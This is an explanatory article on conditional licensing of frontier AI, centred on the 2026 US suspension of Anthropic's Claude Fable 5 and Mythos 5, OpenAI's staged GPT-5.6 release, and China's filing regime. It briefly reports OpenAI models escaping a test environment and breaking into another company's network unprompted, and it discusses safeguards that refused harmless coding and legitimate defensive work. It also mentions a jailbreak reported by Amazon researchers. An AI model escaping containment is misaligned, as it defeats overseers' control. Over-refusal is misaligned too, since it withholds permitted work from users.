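# Conditional licensing of frontier AI and its effects on developer compliance

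## What is a conditional licence, and what counts as an extra condition?

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An authority grants a conditional licence, or keeps it in force, only if the holder meets certain requirements. For example, a bar may sell alcohol provided that it stops at midnight and turns away minors. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some company heads have proposed conditional licences for frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest current capability. The licences would apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

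Licensing authorities sometimes ask for more than their published rules require. A company may comply, promise to comply but fall short, or avoid the authority by delaying, moving abroad or never applying. For AI, this issue was largely theoretical until 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

### Licence, approval, certification, accession

The driving licence is the most familiar kind of licence. A person who drives without one breaks the law, however well they drive. Some statutes call the same thing an approval. For example, a pharmaceutical company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Certification, in which an authorised body finds that an applicant meets a standard, usually has less legal force because holding the certificate is often optional. A farmer can sell eggs without organic certification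 but can't label them organic. Accession is the process by which an organisation of states admits a new member, as the European Union admitted Croatia in 2013. A state that stays outside breaks no law but goes without the benefits of membership, and the existing members decide when it has done enough to join.

Ordinary usage is looser than this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its procedure for new aircraft designs "type certification", but it is a licence in the sense used here because no manufacturer may produce and sell a new design without it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for regulating frontier AI modelled on the FAA's approach, uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Constitutional Law and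 AI Governance* (2025) calls the same idea a "licensing and certification framework".

An index of governance capacity, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), goes further and combines approval, licensing and filing requirements into a single indicator. But a company that files only tells the government what it is doing and carries on. Unlike a licensing authority, the official who receives the form has no approval to withhold, and so has little to bargain with. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path from filing to licensing. Companies would at first notify the government of planned training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce a model. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and later still to wait for a regulator's consent, which is the only one of these requirements that would be a licence.

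Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that control over release works like a licence although no law requires one. A government has this control if it can get a company to hold back a model.

### Stated criteria and extra conditions

Stated criteria are the requirements that an authority publishes before an applicant applies. The 2023 framework for AI legislation from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley includes a short example. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, a licence depends on the developer maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. An extra condition is any requirement for getting or keeping the licence that is not among the stated criteria. Suppose a developer had all those programmes and then learned that it must also keep its model weights (the numbers that determine a model's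 behaviour) on machines chosen by the government. That requirement would be an extra condition even if it were sensible.

Open-ended criteria make it harder to tell extra conditions from the licence's own. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer draw up the list of requirements together during training, after the developer has applied, so the developer knows the procedure in advance but not the list. An item that only spells out how a published standard applies to the model adds nothing new, but an item with no basis in any published standard is an extra condition, even if it was set through the official procedure. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, noted in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a licence to deploy a model could also carry retroactive requirements on how the developer had trained it. If the regulator published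 those requirements after training had begun, a company could meet them only by luck or by training again.

Extra conditions fall into four kinds. A late condition arrives after the application, when the developer has already spent its money on training and is badly placed to refuse. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars. An unrelated condition has no connection with the purpose of the regime, so complying with it makes nobody safer. An example is a body that exists to prevent catastrophes making demands about where a company builds its next office. A single-applicant condition binds one company but not its rivals, so that company loses market position as well as money. An informal condition is made in a telephone call or a meeting. Without a document, it is hard for the company to prove that it has complied or for a court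 to review the demand.

A single demand can be of several kinds at once. Suppose a developer has submitted a complete application, and an official calls to suggest that the application would move faster if the company sold its model to a government department at a discount. The demand is late, unrelated to safety, informal and made of no other applicant. If the licensor had published the discount in advance as a requirement for everyone, it would have been a stated criterion, though perhaps a bad one, and not an extra condition.

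Extra conditions can be legitimate. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the unexpected appearance of dangerous capabilities, sometimes after release, as one of the main reasons to regulate frontier models. It calls for developers to repeat risk assessments and change safeguards when that happens. A licensor who could never add a requirement late would have to either ignore dangers found in testing or refuse the licence.

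### Participation, compliance and safety

Saying that a condition "worked" can refer to participation, compliance or the safety result. Participation means entering the licensing regime rather than staying out, moving elsewhere or delaying. Compliance means doing what a condition requires after accepting it. A company's promise to do this, or its own report that it has, is not by itself compliance. The safety result is the reduction in harm that the licensor imposed the condition to achieve.

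An extra condition can raise the compliance rate among licence holders while reducing the number of developers that comply. If, for example, nine of ten developers apply for a licence and six of them keep its conditions, the compliance rate is 67 per cent. The licensor then adds a condition, and the three developers that were breaking the rules no longer apply, nor does one that was keeping them. The remaining five all comply, so the rate rises to 100 per cent, although one fewer developer is complying and half the industry is now outside the scheme.

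A developer can also comply fully without any gain in safety. The clearest example is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would forbid a developer to deploy a covered model unless the developer takes part in a federal testing programme and hands over materials on request, including code, training data and weights. The programme would test the model and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but the model would not have to pass the tests. A developer whose model did alarmingly badly could release it as soon as the report arrived and still comply fully. The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover use inside the company, although *Certified Safe* puts unsanctioned internal use first among the difficulties of enforcement.

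Older regimes had the same weakness when their tests measured the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, the control laboratory of the drug maker S.E. Massengill cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and over 100 people died. The company would have complied fully with a law that required only those checks. Safety can also improve when participation falls, as when a developer shelves a dangerous model rather than apply for a licence.

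A developer's choice depends a good deal on whether it believes the authority's threats and assurances. A credible threat is a penalty for breach that the applicant believes the authority will apply. A credible assurance is a promise, which the applicant believes, that meeting the conditions will bring the permission and no further demands. Senator Lindsey Graham described a threat to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at a May 2023 hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Graham said that an agency that issues a licence and can take it away gives companies a reason to behave, because they "could actually be taken out of business", and Altman agreed. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, includes an assurance that new applications would get automatic approval if they closely resembled ones already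 licensed and brought no significant gain in capability.

The 2025 bill is lopsided by this measure. Its fine of at least $1 million a day comes to at least $365 million a year, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged enough to hurt even the largest companies. Developers of smaller models would have some assurance, since the Secretary of Energy could not change which systems the Act covers without a joint resolution of Congress. Developers of covered models would have much less, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on the number of requests. Extra conditions similarly reduce assurance, because a developer that has met every published condition and then receives another demand has some reason to expect more.

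### Proposals to license frontier AI, 2023 to 2025

The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 drew public attention to the idea. Altman told the senators that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Later, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want one, and said her company preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology. When Graham pressed her, she agreed that some tools might need a licence.

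Anderljung and colleagues published their paper two months later. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They set out three ways of securing compliance with safety standards, in rising order of severity: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that punishes breaches afterwards, and a licence that the developer must hold beforehand. The licence to deploy would be "granted and sustained" if the company demonstrated compliance with a specified set of standards. This wording leaves little room for extra conditions, because a developer that meets the standards gets the licence. They thought a second licence, for development, might also be necessary, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. They wrote that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that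 applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a licensing framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework would have covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent body would have run the regime, with the power to audit any company seeking a licence.

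The 2024 proposals gave more detail on how licensing would work. Smith described separate licences for the data centre, the training and the deployment. In his example, Microsoft would hold the data centre licence, and OpenAI would apply first to train a model there and then to release it. *Certified Safe* proposed that developers get authorisation before any training run above a high threshold of computing power, and that the regulator monitor the run.

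Hawley and Blumenthal asked for less in the bill they introduced on 29 September 2025 than they had in their framework. The bill would set up a programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would ban developers from deploying those systems unless they take part. It doesn't call this a licence, but the ban would have much the same effect. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The AGORA archive of AI legislation still listed the bill as proposed and not enacted in a text it collected in February 2026.

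### The case for licensing and the case against

The main argument for a licence is that it lets a regulator act before harm occurs. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards, and some harms from frontier AI might be too large to compensate or, as with stolen weights, impossible to reverse. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the model, while the regulator can still refuse. *Certified Safe* adds that few companies can afford to train such models and that they go through similar stages, so a regulator would have few applicants and obvious points at which to require approval.

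Opponents reply that licence requirements would protect established companies. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues in its subtitle that non-proliferation "only benefits incumbents". According to Reason (2023), large companies can spend heavily on dealing with officials, win favourable terms, and shape requirements to keep newcomers out. Proponents concede part of this. Smith warned that overly complex rules could entrench a handful of powerful firms, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller ones.

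A different objection is that nobody yet knows what to test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI without changes. They pointed to the difficulty of defining the product and to Knightian uncertainty, where no one can assign probabilities. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) favoured incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, which would let the government learn about the risks without a new super-regulator whose powers overlapped with existing agencies' powers.

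The objection that licensing favours incumbents seems weaker against published criteria than against extra conditions. At a hundred million dollars each, training runs already exclude most would-be entrants, and a fixed list of requirements is at least the same for everyone. A condition that an official can add, soften or drop in conversation most favours the company with the most lawyers in Washington. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* counts flexible rulemaking by agencies among the merits of an approval scheme. It probably is one, given how fast the models change, but the same flexibility lets a licensor ask for more than its published criteria require.

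## What did the US government ask for when it held back frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government held back new models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, although the country had no licensing law for AI. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company turned both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at first. Both companies complied, and by 9 July the public could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Most of the evidence comes from the parties involved: an executive order, three letters from the Commerce Secretary, company posts and testimony to Congress.

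### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks against hackers, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to build a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are above it.

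By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that took part could ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, and could give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The developer could also help officials choose the partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The order sets no limit on the time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

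Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports.

The order gives developers a procedure but no published standard. It does not define "covered frontier model", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this gap among the matters Congress might consider. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a designation based on a classified record. Still, the order places few demands on developers, who can decline to take part. Those that take part provide access and some consultation, but have no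 duty to change their models or wait for consent.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch.

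At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs an export licence the general rules do not require.

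The order covered "deemed exports". US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore treated a Canadian engineer in San Francisco the same as a customer in Toronto, and Anthropic's own foreign staff lost access too. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The only sure way to comply was to disable both models for everyone, which Anthropic did within hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls to evaluate the nationality of AI users.

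Lutnick cited the risk of diversion, meaning that a product ends up with someone who should not have it. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers soon sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

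The letter didn't describe the evidence. Anthropic gave its account of the trigger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could match the most worrying result in the report. The company argued that such a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people, since by that standard nobody could release a new model. Anthropic was testing its own product and has an interest in the results, but the government has not published any tests in response.

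An informal request may have come before the formal order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 from the market voluntarily. The administration said the company failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If both accounts are right, Lutnick imposed a compulsory licence only after persuasion had failed.

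The demand came three days after release and applied only to Anthropic. It was also an extra condition, because neither the order of 2 June nor any published rule for AI models required Anthropic to have a licence to serve a foreign customer.

### Partial clearance and withdrawal

The two sides began bargaining almost immediately. GMT8 Press (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 18 June Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation and quicker handling of security risks. This evidence is thin, but it fits a Politico report, relayed by the Miami Herald, that the company and the government were drafting a joint framework for judging AI security risks and deciding when the government could step in.

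Others were pressing Lutnick to relent. *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (Kachwala, 15 June) reported that security leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe had asked the administration to lift the restrictions because they hampered defence against cyberattacks. In a letter three days later, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new use of export controls and raised its implications for the rest of the industry.

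On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which Axios saw. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove put the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list "at any time".

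The list is much like the "trusted partners" of Executive Order 14409, but under the order a developer would choose partners together with the government and could withdraw if it disliked the choice. Anthropic did not have that option, because an organisation missing from the list needed a licence from Commerce to lawfully share the model with its foreign staff.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick as saying publicly that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, but he did not explain what had reduced those risks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, especially about foreign access. Fable 5 became available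 again worldwide on 1 July.

When Commerce withdrew the controls, it warned that it could reimpose them if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed, according to a Reuters account of the letter in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic therefore had to keep its commitments to stay on the market, but it could still lose access to its customers even if it kept them all.

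### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentions three commitments. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists much the same ones. Anthropic's post of the same day contains four, which overlap with the three but go further. The table shows them alongside the original demand and the technical fix.

| Subject | Commerce's letter of 30 June | Anthropic's post of 30 June | Demanded, offered or already in place |
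|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign users | No licence needed any longer | Fable 5 back on sale worldwide | Demanded on 12 June, dropped on 30 June |
| New classifier | Not among the three reported commitments | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | New; built with the government, but unclear whether officials demanded it |
| Security risks | Find and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, share new safeguards for testing | A condition from 30 June; some monitoring already in place |
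| Future releases | Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models | Expanded early access to models and safeguards, with staff to help the testers | A condition from 30 June; early testing already in place, expansion offered |
| Malicious activity | Report it to the government | Share threat intelligence before publication | A condition from 30 June; unclear how much is new |
| Joint research | Not among the three reported commitments | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power | Offered, as an expansion of existing work |
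| Industry standard | Not among the three reported commitments | Work towards a shared voluntary standard | Offered |

Only the licence requirement of 12 June is clearly a demand. The three commitments became conditions on 30 June, but the letters don't show who proposed them, and the reported mid-June proposal suggests that at least some came from Anthropic. Anthropic's best product was off the market at the time, so any offer it made was not entirely voluntary.

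Anthropic was already doing a fair amount of what it promised. The company wrote that its four commitments mixed existing work with new proposals, though it didn't say which was which. It had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. An earlier agreement gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to the company's major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Early access to safeguards also had a precedent, since officials had tested Fable 5's before the launch. The research teams and the computing power look like the largest additions, and neither is among the commitments that Reuters found in Lutnick's letter.

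None of the three commitments in the letter limits who may use the models, although the legal ground was that foreign intelligence services might get hold of them. Foreign customers had Fable 5 back the next day. A condition aimed directly at diversion would have covered who the users are, for example by requiring checks on customers in certain countries. Stronger safeguards and quicker reporting could still reduce what a foreign service would gain from Fable 5, because it would have to get past the safeguards to do much harm.

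The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic said the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse more harmless requests than those of any earlier model, and many users had complained.

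How much safety the public got in return depends on how dangerous the weakness was. Anthropic found that weaker models already on open sale could do the same things. If that is right, blocking the technique in one model hardly slows an attacker, who can use another. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

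### Whether the suspension caused the commitments

There is little doubt that the legal threat caused Anthropic to withdraw the models. The company had given no sign of wanting to do so, and it obeyed the order within hours despite publicly disagreeing with it.

The suspension probably made Anthropic's commitments larger and brought them sooner, but some of them would likely have come anyway, because the company was already moving in that direction. It had spent the ten weeks up to 30 June working with officials on the approach in the executive order, and the suspension covered less than three of those weeks. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. It also had a commercial reason to repair relations with the government. Bove reported that the company, valued at $965 billion in May, had filed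 papers for a stock market listing, which a dispute with Washington could obstruct.

It is also hard to tell what changed Lutnick's mind. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and made its promises, CAISI ran tests, a customer sued, and security experts and members of Congress complained. Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation. That may be true, but an official retreating from an unpopular order would also have had reason to say it.

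Whether Anthropic keeps its promises will only show in how it handles the next serious jailbreak and the next release.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model family ready while Anthropic's models were still offline. It had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At their request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, but accepted it as the surest route to a wide release within weeks.

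Press reports make the request sound firmer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, and adds that the approval criteria were unclear. According to a second-hand account in Techopedia, Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. If he did, the warning was an informal condition.

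CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a green light, and the models went on general release two days later. A White House official denied this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies. But a week earlier Lutnick had publicly described his department's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Quartz (2026), Altman also spoke of an approval process and named Lutnick among the officials involved.

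The official was formally right, since no published order forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, and OpenAI itself described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) reported. In practice, the government asked for a delay, tested the model and then let the release go ahead, which is de facto licensing. OpenAI also knew what could happen to a company that refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026).

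Anthropic's suspension may have frightened OpenAI into compliance, as the timing and Kessler's remark suggest, but OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. It had already been discussing its releases with the government, and it gave its own reasons for a phased release: the models were a large step up in capability, and benchmarks could not capture every way people might misuse them.

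Anthropic lost all sales of its newest models for two weeks and of Fable 5 for 18 days, while OpenAI sold only to a short list of customers for 13 days. A developer comparing these outcomes would probably agree to an informal request before it became an order. Neither company avoided the regime, and it's hard to see how either could have. Lutnick's order applied to foreign users everywhere, so Anthropic could not have escaped it by launching abroad.

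### The framework that nobody outside could read

Officials answered complaints about improvisation by saying that a regular process was coming. The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, and the White House planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August. An official confirmed this but did not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

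By September a coalition from left and right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies were the ones that had read the rules. The preview had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It seems to have still been unpublished in early December, when officials were already setting dates for the separate White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

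The executive order called only for the benchmark to be classified, and there is a reasonable argument for keeping that part of the framework secret. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn what worries the NSA. Publishing a list of steps, deadlines and rights of appeal would reveal very little.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the government is applying its stated criteria or adding conditions. If an official tells a developer to delay a release by another month, a large company that has read the framework can check whether the demand is in it and object if it isn't, but a small company has to take the official's word. Courts, journalists and rivals can't easily check either. This supports the old complaint that licensing favours incumbents, even though the scheme is voluntary and officially not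 a licence.

### The government's case and the critics' case

The government's best argument is that waiting could have been dangerous. The report of a jailbreak came after Fable 5 was on sale, the framework wasn't due until August, and officials who believed that a hostile intelligence service might exploit the weakness had reason to act sooner. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said that this type of letter, unlike a decision on a licence application, didn't need sign-off from other departments. That made it quicker to issue, but fewer people had a chance to spot a mistake.

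In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Five senators cited the incident in a letter on 3 August and wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The incident strengthens the general case for government action on dangerous models. It gives much less support to the 12 June order, which concerned people misusing a model rather than a model acting on its own.

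The same senators were among the sharpest critics of the government's method. They argued that even justified interventions do harm if they are unpredictable, because developers might delay releases or divert resources from frontier work, and customers might switch to Chinese models that seem more dependable. They noted that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, and that the victim of July's break-in had to investigate it with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The share price is weak evidence, because investors may have had other reasons to buy. The refusals are stronger evidence. They came from safeguards that were too strict for legitimate defensive work, and the fix for Fable 5 made its safeguards stricter. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers also saw a risk in depending on American models and called Washington's power over access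 a "kill switch".

The senators also asked which laws allowed officials to require changes to a model, formally or informally, under the threat of export controls, and how the government recorded those changes. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected more rules on frontier releases.

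The government may have singled out Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove. That dispute gave the administration a motive to be harsh. But a different department issued the order of 12 June and lifted it within three weeks, and OpenAI faced restrictions too. OpenAI's gentler treatment could reflect favouritism, or it could be because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and OpenAI agreed to wait. The senators asked for criteria that would treat developers with comparable models consistently. If the government had published such criteria before June, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 failed a test that GPT-5.6 passed.

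## Where else do AI developers face conditions beyond the written rules?

Before the US Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several governments had already asked AI companies for more than the law plainly required. Chinese officials were testing models with their own questions before letting the public use them. The European Union had published a voluntary code, which Meta refused to sign. For two weeks in 2024, India told companies to get permission before releasing untested models. The US government had also asked Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, for a share of its sales in China, which is a close comparison although it concerns chips rather than models.

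### China: filing and the officials' own questions

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures cover text, images, audio and video but exclude research and a company's internal tools. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Its service must also respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the state prohibits, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) explains.

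In China, filing works more like a licence than a notification, because regulators act against public services that have not filed. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a national campaign that targeted unfiled models in its first phase, and says local penalties mostly concerned content and filing. By June 2025, platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents under the local regulator's guidance. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), though some of these may have been filed.

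The security assessment follows a 2024 technical document, the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which a national standard replaced in November 2025. The provider tests its own service and submits a report. The 2024 document lists 29 risks of illegal or unhealthy content, including subversion, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. In one test, the provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

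The measures refer to filing an algorithm, but in practice a generative AI product needs two filings, one for the algorithm with the national regulator and one for the generative service with its provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, attribute the provincial filing to the interim measures, so it is probably an interpretation of the rules and not an addition to them.

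The officials' own tests are harder to defend as interpretation. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, was making companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot submit their models to reviews in which officials asked batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company guessed at the problem and talked to other firms before the model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months. A question about Xi may simply apply the published duty to respect socialist values, but a company that doesn't know why it failed can't tell whether the official applied that standard or added to it. Officials also ask the questions after the company has applied, so any condition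 they add is informal and comes late in the process.

Companies have applied anyway, in growing numbers. Cui (2025) reports 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. It had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By then, local authorities had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed. As ABC Color cautions, these figures count services, not models or companies. They also leave out every developer that failed, gave up or never applied, so they can't show how many developers the officials' questions deterred.

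A Chinese developer has strong reasons to stay, since more than 700 million people in the country use generative AI. The city of Beijing also gives applicants one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The guidance probably makes a successful filing more predictable, but private meetings also give officials a convenient opportunity to make informal demands.

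Developers adjust mostly by changing their products. Chinese chatbots, for example, decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Apple turned to a local partner, Alibaba, for the AI features of iPhones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025. By November 2026 Apple had extended its Chinese filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

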